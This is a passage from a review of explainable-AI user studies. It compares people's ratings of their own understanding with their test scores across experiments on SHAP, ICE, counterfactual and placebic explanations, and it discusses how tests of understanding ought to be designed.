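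The interview questions may also have encouraged guessing, because asking which three features mattered most implies there is an answer. This is less of a concern in the 200-person study, which offered "cannot infer" for every statement. A later trial by the interview team offered a similar option, but people who saw explanations without further help recognised only 29% of the unanswerable questions for SHAP and 16% for ICE.

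### Leaky explanations

Xuan and colleagues attribute these errors to what they call leaky explanations. The name comes from software development, where a leaky abstraction is a simplified interface that people can't use correctly without knowing some of the details it was meant to hide. An explanation is leaky when readers can't tell what follows from it without knowing something hidden about how it works.

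For example, an ICE curve varies one of Alex's features and keeps the others fixed. People can see whether a higher payment rate would help Alex without knowing this, but they need to know it to realise that the curve may look different for an applicant whose other values differ. The chart doesn't indicate that questions about other applicants require this knowledge, so people make an assumption about how the chart works and base their answer on it.

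A leaky explanation differs from one with limited scope, which only leaves things out. A train timetable leaves out fares, but readers don't try to calculate them from the departure times. An ICE curve leaves out importance, but users can easily mistake its slope for importance. The same explanation can be adequate for one question and leaky for another.

Leakiness also differs from cognitive bias. It concerns why a reader has to assume anything, whereas a bias can influence which assumption they make. Confirmation bias, for example, would favour an assumption that fits what the reader already believes. But even an unbiased reader who lacked the hidden detail would have to guess or admit to not knowing.

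If the only problem were limited scope, giving people the missing information in a second explanation should be enough. But if the explanation is leaky, people also need to learn why the first one could not support their conclusion. Xuan and colleagues tested this in the later stages of the same nine interviews and in a trial with 316 people.

The idea is still rather loose as a theory, because almost any explanation is leaky for some question and the idea doesn't predict which assumption people will make. It is most useful together with a list of the questions people ask.

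### Filling in what the AI had in mind

In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) go further towards predicting what people will assume. They argue that people understand an AI's behaviour partly through folk concepts, the everyday ideas they use to explain what other people do. Their paper is a conceptual analysis based on earlier psychology and includes no new experiment.

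Their main example is a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. Dirt on its camera caused it to misread a 20 km/h sign as 50, so it was going too fast when it hit a bump and left the road. A full account of the crash has four parts:

- **Internal representation:** how the car's software represented the situation, here as a 50 km/h limit.
- **Representation causes:** the things that led to this representation, here the sign and the dirty camera.
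- **External causes:** things that affected the outcome without affecting the representation, here the bump.
- **Contrast case:** what would have happened otherwise. With a clean camera, the car would have driven at 20 km/h.

Most AI explanations provide only some of these parts, and people may fill in the rest with their own assumptions. Suppose a model classifies the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and a feature attribution highlights the word "Mexican". The highlighting identifies a cause, but it doesn't show whether the model treats the word as a country or as a type of food. One reader may expect the model to respond differently to "Indian", while another may expect it to respond differently to "fish". Neither would discover a mistake until they saw the model classify another review.

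The lack of a stated contrast case could also explain why people confuse a feature's SHAP share with the effect of changing that feature. Someone who reads that a credit item added 15 points to an applicant's risk may compare that applicant with one who has no credit item, rather than with the average applicant.

The account fits some of the interview errors better than others. People could take a steep curve as a sign of importance just because they have a mistaken idea about charts, without any particular belief about how the AI represents the world. The interviewers also didn't ask what people thought each feature meant to the AI, so the interviews don't test this part of the theory.

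Jacovi and colleagues consider an explanation successful if the person's mental model is coherent, meaning that further observations of the AI's behaviour don't contradict it. This is a reasonable standard for people who use an AI every day and can revise their ideas when it surprises them. It is much weaker for a loan applicant who sees only one decision, because nothing is likely to contradict even a badly mistaken picture.

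### Do experts do better?

Experts also misread explanations, although experience seems to help. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied data scientists who used either SHAP or a generalized additive model, whose effects can be plotted one feature at a time. They watched 11 at work and surveyed another 197. All had access to a tutorial.

The researchers planted six errors in the data for the 11 participants to find. For instance, they replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. One participant noticed the spike and accepted it, saying "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six errors but rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

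In the survey, only 5.6% of participants accurately described what the score axis in a local explanation meant, and another 16.4% gave a partly accurate description. More than half (54.6%) did not understand the axis at all. Describing an axis in one's own words is hard, but some participants made basic errors, such as mistaking the scores for the model's predictions.

People with more machine learning experience did better on multiple-choice questions about the charts. Confidence in understanding the charts also correlated with accuracy on these questions (*r* = 0.49), so the data scientists' sense of understanding was somewhat reliable. However, the charts contained the answers to these questions, and even in the 200-person study, confidence was a reasonable guide when the explanation contained the answer.

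Collaris and his co-authors found similar confusion in 2022. They told Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, that many of the data scientists they interviewed expected the explanation techniques to work differently from how they actually work (*Data scientists don’t always ask questions persistently enough*). Some even expected feature importance to combine two incompatible techniques.

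A more recent study suggests that expertise may change the type of mistake people make. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore Titanic passenger data using SHAP. The novices examined the charts closely and tended to treat them as the truth about the data. The experts were more sceptical and often relied on their own analysis, but several wrongly blamed SHAP for problems in the data or the model.

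On ten multiple-choice questions, the novices averaged 80.9% and the experts 74.2%, with similar confidence. With only 23 people, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The novices also had some training in data science, so they were not lay users. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the gap to the novices having studied the charts thoroughly while the experts skimmed them.

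## Do ratings and test scores come apart in other studies?

Misreading an explanation would matter less if people felt unsure afterwards. In the loan study they often felt fairly confident, but that study had no comparison group without explanations. Other experiments included such a group and recorded both how people rated the system or their understanding of it, and how well they did on a test. Explanations sometimes raised both ratings and test scores, sometimes only one, and sometimes neither.

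### Showing people how an admissions algorithm works

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested 199 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. About 70% of them said they knew little or nothing about algorithms. The model sorted applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", using 15 attributes such as test scores. It was linear, so it had none of the interactions that misled the brother in the toy loan example.

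Each person saw one of five web pages. The plainest only listed the attributes that the algorithm considers. Two static pages showed a fixed set of applicants with the decision for each, and two interactive pages let people change an applicant's details and watch the decision change. One static page and one interactive page also had a bar chart showing how the weighted attributes added up to the decision. Cheng and colleagues call the pages with this chart "white-box" and those without it "black-box".

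Participants then answered 12 questions, with a bonus for correct answers. They predicted decisions, chose the change that would help an applicant most, and said what would happen if an attribute whose name was hidden increased. They also rated their agreement with "I understand the admission algorithm" from 1 to 7. The averages below come from the study's regression estimates.

| Page | Correct answers out of 12 | Rating out of 7 | Minutes spent |
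|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.63 | 4.70 | 4.8 |
| Static, no chart | 5.18 | 4.98 | 5.9 |
| Static, with chart | 5.97 | 5.00 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, no chart | 6.94 | 5.34 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, with chart | 7.50 | 5.39 | 11.9 |

Compared with the list, both interactive pages significantly raised scores and ratings. The static page with the chart significantly raised only scores. The static page without the chart did not significantly raise either, although according to the paper's text all four pages improved scores.

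Cheng and colleagues concluded that showing people a model's workings improves their understanding without making them feel that they understand more. They suggest that the chart may hold confidence down because it reveals how complicated the model is or because reading it is tiring. If so, charts like this would be useful to anyone worried about overconfidence.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it seems. The published advantage of 1.09 questions for white-box pages appears to be the difference between the static page with the chart and both plainer pages combined, including the bare list. Between pages that differ only in the chart, the gap is 0.8 of a question for the static pages and 0.6 for the interactive ones. Neither gap would be statistically significant alone, though both are in the same direction.

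The chart may have raised ratings too. Across the five pages, each extra correct answer goes with a rating about 0.23 points higher. At that rate, the chart should have raised ratings by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, too little for a study of this size to detect. The five groups also rank in the same order on ratings and test scores, so at least on average, people who had learned more felt they had learned more.

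Differences between individuals are better evidence that ratings and scores can diverge. People who reported more technical literacy rated their understanding higher but did not score higher. People with a bachelor's degree got about 1.1 more answers right but did not rate their understanding higher. These estimates are for people who saw the two plainest pages. Technical literacy was also self-rated, so some people may rate themselves highly on everything. The page a person saw accounted for about a fifth of the variation in scores but only 3% of the variation in ratings.

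People who saw only the list of attributes gave an average rating of 4.70, on the "agree" side of the scale, although nothing on the page showed how the algorithm used those attributes. The crowd workers in the loan study were similarly confident before they saw any explanations. Before receiving any explanations, only 4 of the 24 participants in *Information That Matters* said they did not understand the system well, and participants differed in what they meant by understanding it well. Explanations have limited room to change ratings that start this high and mean different things to different people.

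### Four kinds of explanation and two kinds of decision

The admissions pages all explained the same simple model but differed in how much of it people could see or try out. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, instead compared four kinds of explanation with no explanation. Participants who were given an explanation saw either how important each feature was overall, how much each feature contributed to the prediction at hand, the most similar other cases, or a counterfactual explanation.

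The study had two tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about reoffending. Everyone worked through 32 cases. For each, they made a prediction, saw the model's prediction (with an explanation, unless they were in the control group) and made a final prediction. Afterwards they answered test questions about the model and rated how well they understood it.

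According to the survey by Rong and colleagues, people rated their understanding higher with feature-based explanations, similar cases and counterfactuals. The survey reports higher test scores only for feature importance and counterfactuals. Similar cases therefore seem to have made people feel that they understood the model without helping them answer questions about it. Perhaps a similar case makes a prediction seem sensible but doesn't show which of the shared features mattered.

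The survey's summary doesn't separate the two tasks, but Wang and Yin's main result is that explanations had very different effects in them. The study tested whether explanations improved people's understanding, helped them notice when the model was unsure, and helped them trust it to the right degree. On the unfamiliar task, many of the explanations did none of these things. On the reoffending task, feature contributions did more of them than the other explanations did. An extended version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that this advantage held even for a complex model.

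### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Researchers often ask people whether they are satisfied with an explanation or trust the system, and treat the answers as a sign that the explanation works. Satisfaction and trust are not the same as perceived understanding, and ratings of them can differ from test scores in other ways.

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 people to use an app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applies a standard formula to five features: units of alcohol, body weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether the person has eaten. In 40 practice cases, people gave their own answer and then saw the app's, along with a sentence that differed by group. For a man who had drunk five units, the control group read only that he was over the limit. The causal group read that he was over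 the limit because he drank five units. The counterfactual group read that he would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of five. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations, and filled in questionnaires on satisfaction and trust.

| Sentence | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Trust (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
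| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People who read counterfactuals were much more satisfied and trusting than people who read causal sentences, but not significantly more accurate. Warren and colleagues call this a dissociation and warn that some explanations may make people "feel better about" an AI system without giving them any insight into it.

The pattern is reversed when we compare the counterfactual group with the control group. The counterfactual group made significantly more accurate predictions but was not significantly more satisfied or trusting. Warren and colleagues accept that, on this comparison, counterfactuals did not create undue satisfaction or trust. It would be more accurate to say that people disliked the causal sentences than that counterfactuals gave them false reassurance. They had some reason for this dislike, since "because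 he drank five units" repeats a number already on the screen, while the counterfactual adds that the same man would be under the limit with three units.

None of the groups learned much. Half the cases were over the limit, so always giving the same answer would be right half the time. Accuracy did improve between practice and test for gender and for whether the person had eaten, but not for the three features that can take many values. The improvement did not depend on which sentence people had read, so it probably came from seeing the correct answers.

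Warren and colleagues also describe a clearer case of ratings rising without test scores. In an earlier experiment with a simulated app that recommends insulin doses, some people saw rules that contrasted the recommendation with an alternative. They rated their understanding of the app's decisions higher than people who saw no explanations, but were no better at predicting its recommendations. People in the experiment also tended to follow the app's advice when it was wrong.

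### Explanations with nothing in them

If satisfaction depends mainly on having an explanation at all, an empty one should satisfy people as much as a useful one. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested this by asking 189 participants in the United States to work out when hypothetical people should start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Claiming later brings larger monthly payments but fewer years of them. The correct answers came from an online calculator that uses lifespan, marital status and pension size.

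All participants did ten practice scenarios and saw the best claiming age after each one. A third saw nothing else. Another third also read an empty explanation, which the researchers call "placebic", for example that claiming at 70 brings this person the most money in the long run. The rest read a useful explanation instead, for example that this person will live a long time and should therefore claim late to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then did ten test scenarios without explanations.

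On the test, people missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years after reading useful explanations, 3.05 years after empty ones and 2.87 years after none. Useful explanations were clearly better than empty ones (*p* = 0.0025). Their advantage over no explanation was less certain, because it was significant for the bonus people earned for accurate answers but not for the size of the error (*p* = 0.07).

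Shymanski and colleagues write in their summary that people found empty and useful explanations equally satisfying, but only one of their three ratings supports this. They tested for equivalence, which means checking that any difference between two groups is probably smaller than a chosen margin, here half a point on a seven-point scale. The groups' ratings of how much they liked the AI agent and its explanations passed this test, but their ratings of how well the practice had prepared them did not.

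Participants also rated how much the explanations had helped them understand the scenarios, which is the closest of the three ratings to perceived understanding. Those who had read useful explanations gave somewhat higher ratings, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.09). The experiment therefore shows that people can like an agent that teaches them nothing, but it leaves open whether they can tell that they have learned nothing.

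### Restaurants for five friends

In every experiment described so far, at least one kind of explanation improved ratings or test scores. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered trial with 271 people in which explanations had no significant effect on either measure.

The system in this trial recommends a restaurant to five friends, based on the stars that each friend has given to ten restaurants. It follows one of three rules. The additive rule picks the restaurant with the highest total. "Least misery" looks at the lowest rating each restaurant received and picks the one where this is highest. "Approval voting" picks the restaurant with the most ratings above three stars. Here is how the rules can disagree, with invented ratings:

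| Restaurant | Ratings | Total | Lowest | Ratings above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 3, 1 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4, 2 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 15 | 3 | 0 |

The additive rule recommends A, approval voting recommends B and least misery recommends C.

Each participant saw only one rule in action. In six practice cases, they chose a restaurant, saw the system's choice and chose again. Some also read a one-sentence explanation, and others read the same explanation with a bar chart. All participants then rated how well they understood the system and could predict its choices, did six test tasks, and answered the same rating questions again.

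On average, people got 72% of the tasks right and gave a final rating of 5.5 out of 7.

| Explanation | Predicting the choice | Changing the choice | Spotting a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 52% | 82% |
| Sentence | 81% | 54% | 91% |
| Sentence and chart | 74% | 53% | 84% |

People who read only the sentence did slightly better, so there is no sign that the chart helped. The trial was large enough to detect medium-sized effects but could have missed small ones.

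Waterschoot and colleagues suspect that people stop looking for information once they feel they know enough, and that the friends' ratings and the system's earlier choices gave them that feeling. This seems likely, because someone who has seen six choices can often guess a rule as simple as "highest total", and a sentence stating it then adds little. The sentence for the "least misery" rule was also rather vague, saying only that nobody in the group had a real problem with the restaurant.

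The rule affected both test scores and ratings. Compared with people with approval voting, people with least misery scored significantly higher on the test, and people with the additive rule rated their understanding significantly higher. So the rule with the highest test scores was not necessarily the one people felt they understood best.

Ratings fell after the test, whether or not people had seen explanations, whereas in the loan study taking the test made little difference to ratings. The restaurant tasks may have made people more aware of their difficulties, since those that involved changing the system's choice took almost two minutes each. But Waterschoot and colleagues report no statistical test of the fall, and ratings can drop a little just because people give them twice, as they did among the people who copied out a description of a bedroom.

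### What the survey of 97 papers adds up to

In 2022, Rong and colleagues reported that explanations fairly reliably increase perceived understanding but have mixed effects on demonstrated understanding. They based this contrast on a small share of the papers they reviewed. Their table comparing explanations with no explanations covers 11 papers for each kind of understanding. For perceived understanding, 8 of the 11 found a positive effect. For demonstrated understanding, 4 found only positive effects, 4 found a mixture and 3 found none.

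However, only three papers appear on both lists. In Wang and Yin's study, some explanations raised both ratings and test scores. In the admissions study, explanations raised scores but not ratings, according to the survey. In the study by Bell and colleagues, they raised neither. The rest of the contrast comes from comparing experiments with different people, models and explanations. Perhaps the kinds of explanation that researchers test with questionnaires are also the kinds that people like.

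The tally also overstates the evidence that explanations raise ratings, because one of its eight positive results is the loan study, where the rise in ratings had disappeared by the end of the session. It does not account for effect size or sample size either. The later restaurant trial did not find that explanations raise ratings, so the claim that they reliably do looks weaker now than it did in 2022.

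### Four patterns

In the table below, "rise" means a statistically significant increase over the comparison group. The entries for Wang and Yin follow the survey's summary.

| Pattern | Results |
|---|---|
| Both rise | Admissions: interactive pages compared with a list. Wang and Yin: feature importance and counterfactuals compared with no explanation. |
| Only ratings rise | Insulin app: contrasting rules compared with no explanation. Wang and Yin: similar cases compared with no explanation. Drink-driving: counterfactual sentences compared with causal ones (satisfaction and trust). |
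| Only scores rise | Admissions: static page with the chart compared with a list. Drink-driving: counterfactual sentences compared with outcomes alone. Social Security: useful explanations compared with empty ones. |
| Neither rises | Restaurants: sentences and charts compared with no explanation. Admissions: static page without the chart compared with a list. |

Some of these results could move to another row in a larger study. For example, the static admissions page with the chart would move to the first row if a larger study confirmed its 0.3-point increase in ratings.

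Model complexity explains only part of the pattern. The admissions model and the restaurant rules were both simple, yet explanations helped a great deal with the first and hardly at all with the second. Complexity may affect how hard a task feels more than how accurately people do it. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which more complex rules slowed people down and made the task seem harder, but had little effect on their accuracy.

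What the comparison group already knew seems to matter more. In the admissions study, people who saw only a list of attributes had no decisions to learn from, so a better page could add a lot. The comparison group saw 6 cases with the system's answers in the restaurant experiment and 40 in the drink-driving experiment. People could learn a good deal from these cases, and adding explanations raised scores little or not at all.

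Test scores tend to rise when an explanation contains something that people could not easily have got from the case and its outcome. The useful Social Security explanations gave a reason that applies to other people with long lives, while the empty ones restated the answer. Sometimes the benefit is limited to what the explanations showed. In *Why not both?* (2023), people who saw explanations did better on questions about which features matter most overall, which is exactly what the explanations had shown them. Ratings seem to depend less on content, since people liked the agent that gave empty explanations about as much as the one that gave useful ones.

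The effect of effort is harder to judge. People with interactive admissions pages spent more than twice as long as people with the list, and they also had the largest gains on both measures. They may have learned more because they could try out their guesses, or because they spent longer. The paper also describes people using the pages to answer the quiz, so some may have looked up answers by entering the details from a question. An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving every group the same time and closing the page before the test.

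Feedback may be the most important factor in whether a person's rating matches their score. In the Social Security study, people who made smaller errors said that the practice had prepared them better (*r* = −0.39 between error and rating) and that the explanations had been more helpful (*r* = −0.32). How much they liked the agent was almost unrelated to their errors (*r* = −0.07).

Shymanski and colleagues argue that this makes ratings a poor guide to the quality of explanations, because people give high ratings when they have done well, whatever explanations they received. The same correlations are mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to use ratings to tell whether a particular user has understood. But participants saw their error and their bonus after every scenario, before they gave any ratings, so their ratings may have tracked their performance only because they had just seen how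 they did. A loan applicant who receives a letter of explanation gets no such feedback.

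## What must a test of understanding contain?

A high test score can mislead as easily as a high rating, though the comparisons so far have used scores to check ratings. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested people on a neural network that guesses from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The network is right about 83% of the time, so someone who knew everyone's true income but nothing about the network could predict its output for about 83% of randomly chosen people by giving the true answer.

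Whether a score reflects understanding depends on choices that can look like minor details of the design.

### Answers on the screen

One choice in designing a test is whether people can see the explanation while they answer. If they can, a high score may show only that they can read the chart. In the CoAX study, for example, people added up the chart's signed bars.

Some explanations give the answer away more directly. LIME, a feature attribution method, fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one case. Hase and Bansal point out that LIME's explanations include a predicted probability, which usually reveals the output. They also cite three earlier studies that tested people on the same cases the researchers had just explained.

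Hiding the explanation prevents this, but then the test partly measures memory. The alternative is an explanation that stays in view without revealing the answer, like the highlighting in the time-series experiment by Baer and colleagues.

*Conversational Explanations* (2025) describes another solution. Participants see three image classifiers that give identical answers but different explanations on five images, and they choose the one they think will be most accurate on new images. Because the answers are identical, they can't help participants choose. But the researchers picked images for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations, so people could succeed by choosing the most sensible-looking explanation, without being able to predict what any of the classifiers would do.

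### What a guesser would score

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), each question about the model has five options, so someone guessing at random would get 20% right on average. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) warns that multiple-choice questions also let people recognise an answer they could not have produced themselves. Its test combines questions about facts, predictions of the system's behaviour and written explanations.

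A test also needs enough questions that people are unlikely to score well by guessing. In the loan study by Chromik and colleagues, participants averaged fewer than three correct answers out of eight, and about one guesser in eleven would get at least four right. With 20 two-option questions, only about one guesser in 170 would get 16 or more right.

People who know the subject can guess better, as the income example shows. Hase and Bansal dealt with this by choosing equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs for each true answer, so someone who always gave the true answer would get only half the questions right.

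Half of the test cases are mistakes, but the network makes a mistake only about one time in six, so the score doesn't show how often a user would be right in ordinary use. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) ask for a clear rationale for the cases in a prediction test. A study could also report separate scores for typical cases and for deliberately difficult ones.

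### Questions that expose an interaction

Some tests can't show whether people have noticed that features interact. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) asks users to name the three features they think matter most and scores how well their list matches the SHAP ranking. In the toy loan model, the credit item has an average share of 10 points, ignoring the sign, and the home has 5. The brother could rank them correctly, get full marks and still put his own risk at 60% instead of 40%.

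Forward simulation can miss the same mistake. Someone who knows three of the four risks in the toy model but adds up shares to get the fourth is right in three cases out of four. If the fourth case, applicants with both a credit item and a rural home, made up only 5% of the test, this person would score 95%.

A better test asks how the same change affects two different applicants. For example, it asks what happens to the risk if an applicant in town clears the credit item, and what happens if a rural applicant does. The risk falls by 40 points for the applicant in town and stays the same for the rural one, so anyone who gives the same answer to both questions has missed the interaction. A model with seven features has 21 pairs of features to ask about, so researchers would need to find out beforehand which interactions are strong.

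Researchers must also decide whether to let people decline to answer. Hase and Bansal required a prediction for every case. Otherwise, an explanation that applies to very few cases could look good because people would answer only for those. But forced answers don't show whether people recognise the limits of an explanation. Xuan and colleagues revealed this by offering a "cannot infer" option. A test could require a prediction each time and ask separately whether the explanation supports it.

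### Testing people before and after

Unlike the loan study, Hase and Bansal's experiment tested each person before and after the explanations. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, so they were not strictly lay users. Some took part again with different material, and the analysis covers 39 tests and 2,166 responses. The experiment used the income network and another that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

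In the forward test, participants studied 16 cases with the network's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases, without looking back. Then they studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case with its output and predicted the output for an edited version, first without an explanation of the original case and then with one. Half of the edits changed the output.

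Each participant saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- **LIME** listed up to five features with their weights.
- **Anchor** gave a rule, meaning a set of words or values that makes the same output very likely.
- **Prototype** showed the most similar known case and the features that mattered for the match.
- **Decision Boundary** showed a series of edits that ended with a different output.
- **Composite** combined the other four.

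The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after the explanations. The results by subject and by test are two ways of grouping the same answers.

| Explanation | Incomes | Reviews | Forward test | Counterfactual test | Rating, incomes | Rating, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | **+11.3** | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 | 5.36 | 4.78 |
| Anchor | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 | 4.99 | 3.86 |
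| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** | 4.20 | 4.45 |
| Decision Boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 | 4.61 | 3.85 |
| Composite | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 | 5.10 | 4.47 |

Only the two changes in bold are statistically significant, and both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals from about 2 to 20 points for LIME and from 1 to 18 for Prototype. With 20 comparisons, about one would be significant by chance even if none of the explanations worked. Nobody repeated the test without explanations, so practice could account for some of the gains, though probably not much, because several scores fell or hardly changed.

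A correct explanation may not help when it doesn't apply to the test case. For one review, Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for the network's positive verdict. The edited review replaced that word with "teary", so the explanation no longer applied, but participants still had to choose an answer. Across all the methods, only 7 of the 13 responses to this item were right.

Participants also rated from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Composite had the second-highest ratings for both subjects but barely improved predictions about incomes, while LIME had both the highest rating and the largest gain for incomes. In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation higher were more likely to be right. For incomes, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between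 −2.6 and +5.3 points. Because that range is consistent with either no relationship or a useful one, the study was too small to show that ratings are uninformative.

Some participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned from the 16 cases by the time they made their predictions. They did both in a single session, whereas a refused borrower might apply again months later. Research on explanations seems to lack tests after such a delay. Researchers could hide the explanation during the test to find out what people remember, or leave it in view to imitate the situation of someone who has kept the lender's letter.

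### Predicting an AI or deciding with its help

Many people use an AI to help them make a decision and never need to predict its output. For them, forward simulation is a proxy task, an artificial substitute for their real task. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of task using photographs of 24 plates of food. In one experiment, 183 people predicted whether a simulated AI would judge that fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. In the other, 102 people judged this themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

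Each person who received explanations saw two kinds, one showing four similar plates as examples and the other listing the ingredients the AI had recognised.

| | Predicting the AI | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trust out of 5, examples / ingredients | 3.55 / 3.40 | 3.44 / 3.68 |
| Preferred by most people | Examples (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, examples / ingredients | 40% / 41% | 63% / 48% |

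In the prediction task, people rated the examples higher, but neither kind of explanation led to better scores. In the decision task, people preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but the examples made them better at catching the AI's mistakes. Their ratings of how well they understood the AI's recommendations did not differ. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suspect that people who have to predict an AI study its explanations closely, while people making a decision can ignore them.

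The prediction test had its own weakness, however. Participants saw the true fat content, and the AI was right in 75% of cases. Anyone who always assumed the AI was right would have scored 75%, but participants averaged 64% with each kind of explanation. Results from a test with balanced cases might have agreed better with those from the decision task. The explanations also differed slightly between the two tasks, because only those in the decision task included the AI's recommendation.

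Forward and counterfactual simulation suit the loan applicant better than they suit a doctor who wants a second opinion, because predicting the model's output is closer to her real task. She doesn't have to decide whether she will default, but she wants to know what the lender's model will do if she clears the item on her credit record.

Asking people to think aloud can also change the result. When 11 people made the food decisions while describing their reasoning, 8 preferred the examples, much like the people who had predicted the AI's decisions. Talking probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. The six participants who thought aloud in the loan study may also have explored the table more carefully than they would have silently.

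### When the explanation is partly wrong

A low score could mean that people misunderstood a correct explanation, or that the explanation itself was wrong. Baer and colleagues could distinguish these possibilities because they controlled how correct the highlighting was. They hid the peak or valley that determined the AI's answer among random ups and downs of similar size. To make an explanation less correct, they shifted the highlighting sideways so that part of it covered a neighbouring stretch of the curve.

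The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree. The table shows how they did on the 20 test trials, where guessing would get about half right, and whether they could then name the pattern the AI was using.

| Highlighting in the right place | People | Average accuracy | Named the right pattern | Named a wrong pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 | 31 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 | 25 |
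| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 | 37 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 | 33 |

Accuracy was significantly lower when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was fully correct. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the data were compatible with both no drop and a drop of almost 15 points. Accuracy differed little between 70% and 55%, perhaps because scores at 70% were already close to guessing.

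The averages don't show the split between participants. With fully correct highlighting, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 trials right. With highlighting that was 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Faulty highlighting seems to have stopped people from working out the pattern at all, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate.

People could also learn a plausible but wrong rule from a faulty explanation. If the shifted highlighting repeatedly covers stretches where the curve is rising, a participant might conclude that the AI looks for rising trends, which fits the highlighting but has nothing to do with the AI's answers. Baer and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it separately, and their counts support it only weakly. People named a wrong pattern 74% of the time when the highlighting was 70% correct, but also 61% of the time when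 it was completely correct. The study also had no group without highlighting, so the near-guessing scores could mean that faulty highlighting misled people or only that it failed to help them.

Prediction scores alone would have missed some of these errors. Of the 23 people who scored 16 or more with fully correct highlighting, only 12 named the right pattern and 9 named a wrong one. Luck can't explain scores that high for so many people, although some may have struggled to put the rule into words. Hoffman and colleagues cite similar mismatches in older research, including people who controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or incorrect understanding of it. They recommend more than one kind of test.

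### The satisfaction scale

Even a flawed test is more than many studies include. Baer and colleagues adapted their rating questions from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a widely used questionnaire that Hoffman and colleagues introduced in 2018. They define satisfaction as how far users feel that they understand the system, so the scale measures perceived understanding by design. A recent version, reproduced in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), has eight statements that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements concern whether the explanations:

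- help the person understand how the model works
- are satisfactory
- are detailed enough
- seem complete
- show how to use the model
- are useful for the person's goals
- show how accurate the model is
- help the person judge when to trust it.

Small changes in wording can matter. A 2018 draft was about whether people understood "this explanation", whereas the 2026 version is about whether they understand how the model works. The brother could honestly agree with the draft statement about his sister's explanation and still be wrong about the model.

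Researchers disagree about whether the scale has been validated. Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, call it the only validated measure of satisfaction with AI explanations, while Baer and colleagues say that nobody has validated it psychometrically. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each statement was essential, and found that their answers were consistent across statements. They also had eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones got higher ratings, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

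None of these checks compared the ratings with what people had understood, and a scale can measure a feeling consistently even when the feeling is inaccurate. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, answers to the five adapted statements correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with prediction accuracy (at most 0.24). When only 70% of the highlighting was in the right place, about 40% of people agreed that they understood the AI, although their group predicted barely better than chance.

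### How often researchers test people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched for papers on explainable AI and found 18,254. Only 253 had a title or abstract with terms suggesting an evaluation with people. The researchers removed 16 that were off topic, read the rest, and found that 128 had actually involved people, which is 0.7% of the total.

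The true share is probably higher, because the search would miss user studies whose abstracts used other words. Suh and colleagues cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences in which about one in five included an evaluation with users. They also note that even a tenfold undercount would bring their own figure to only 7%.

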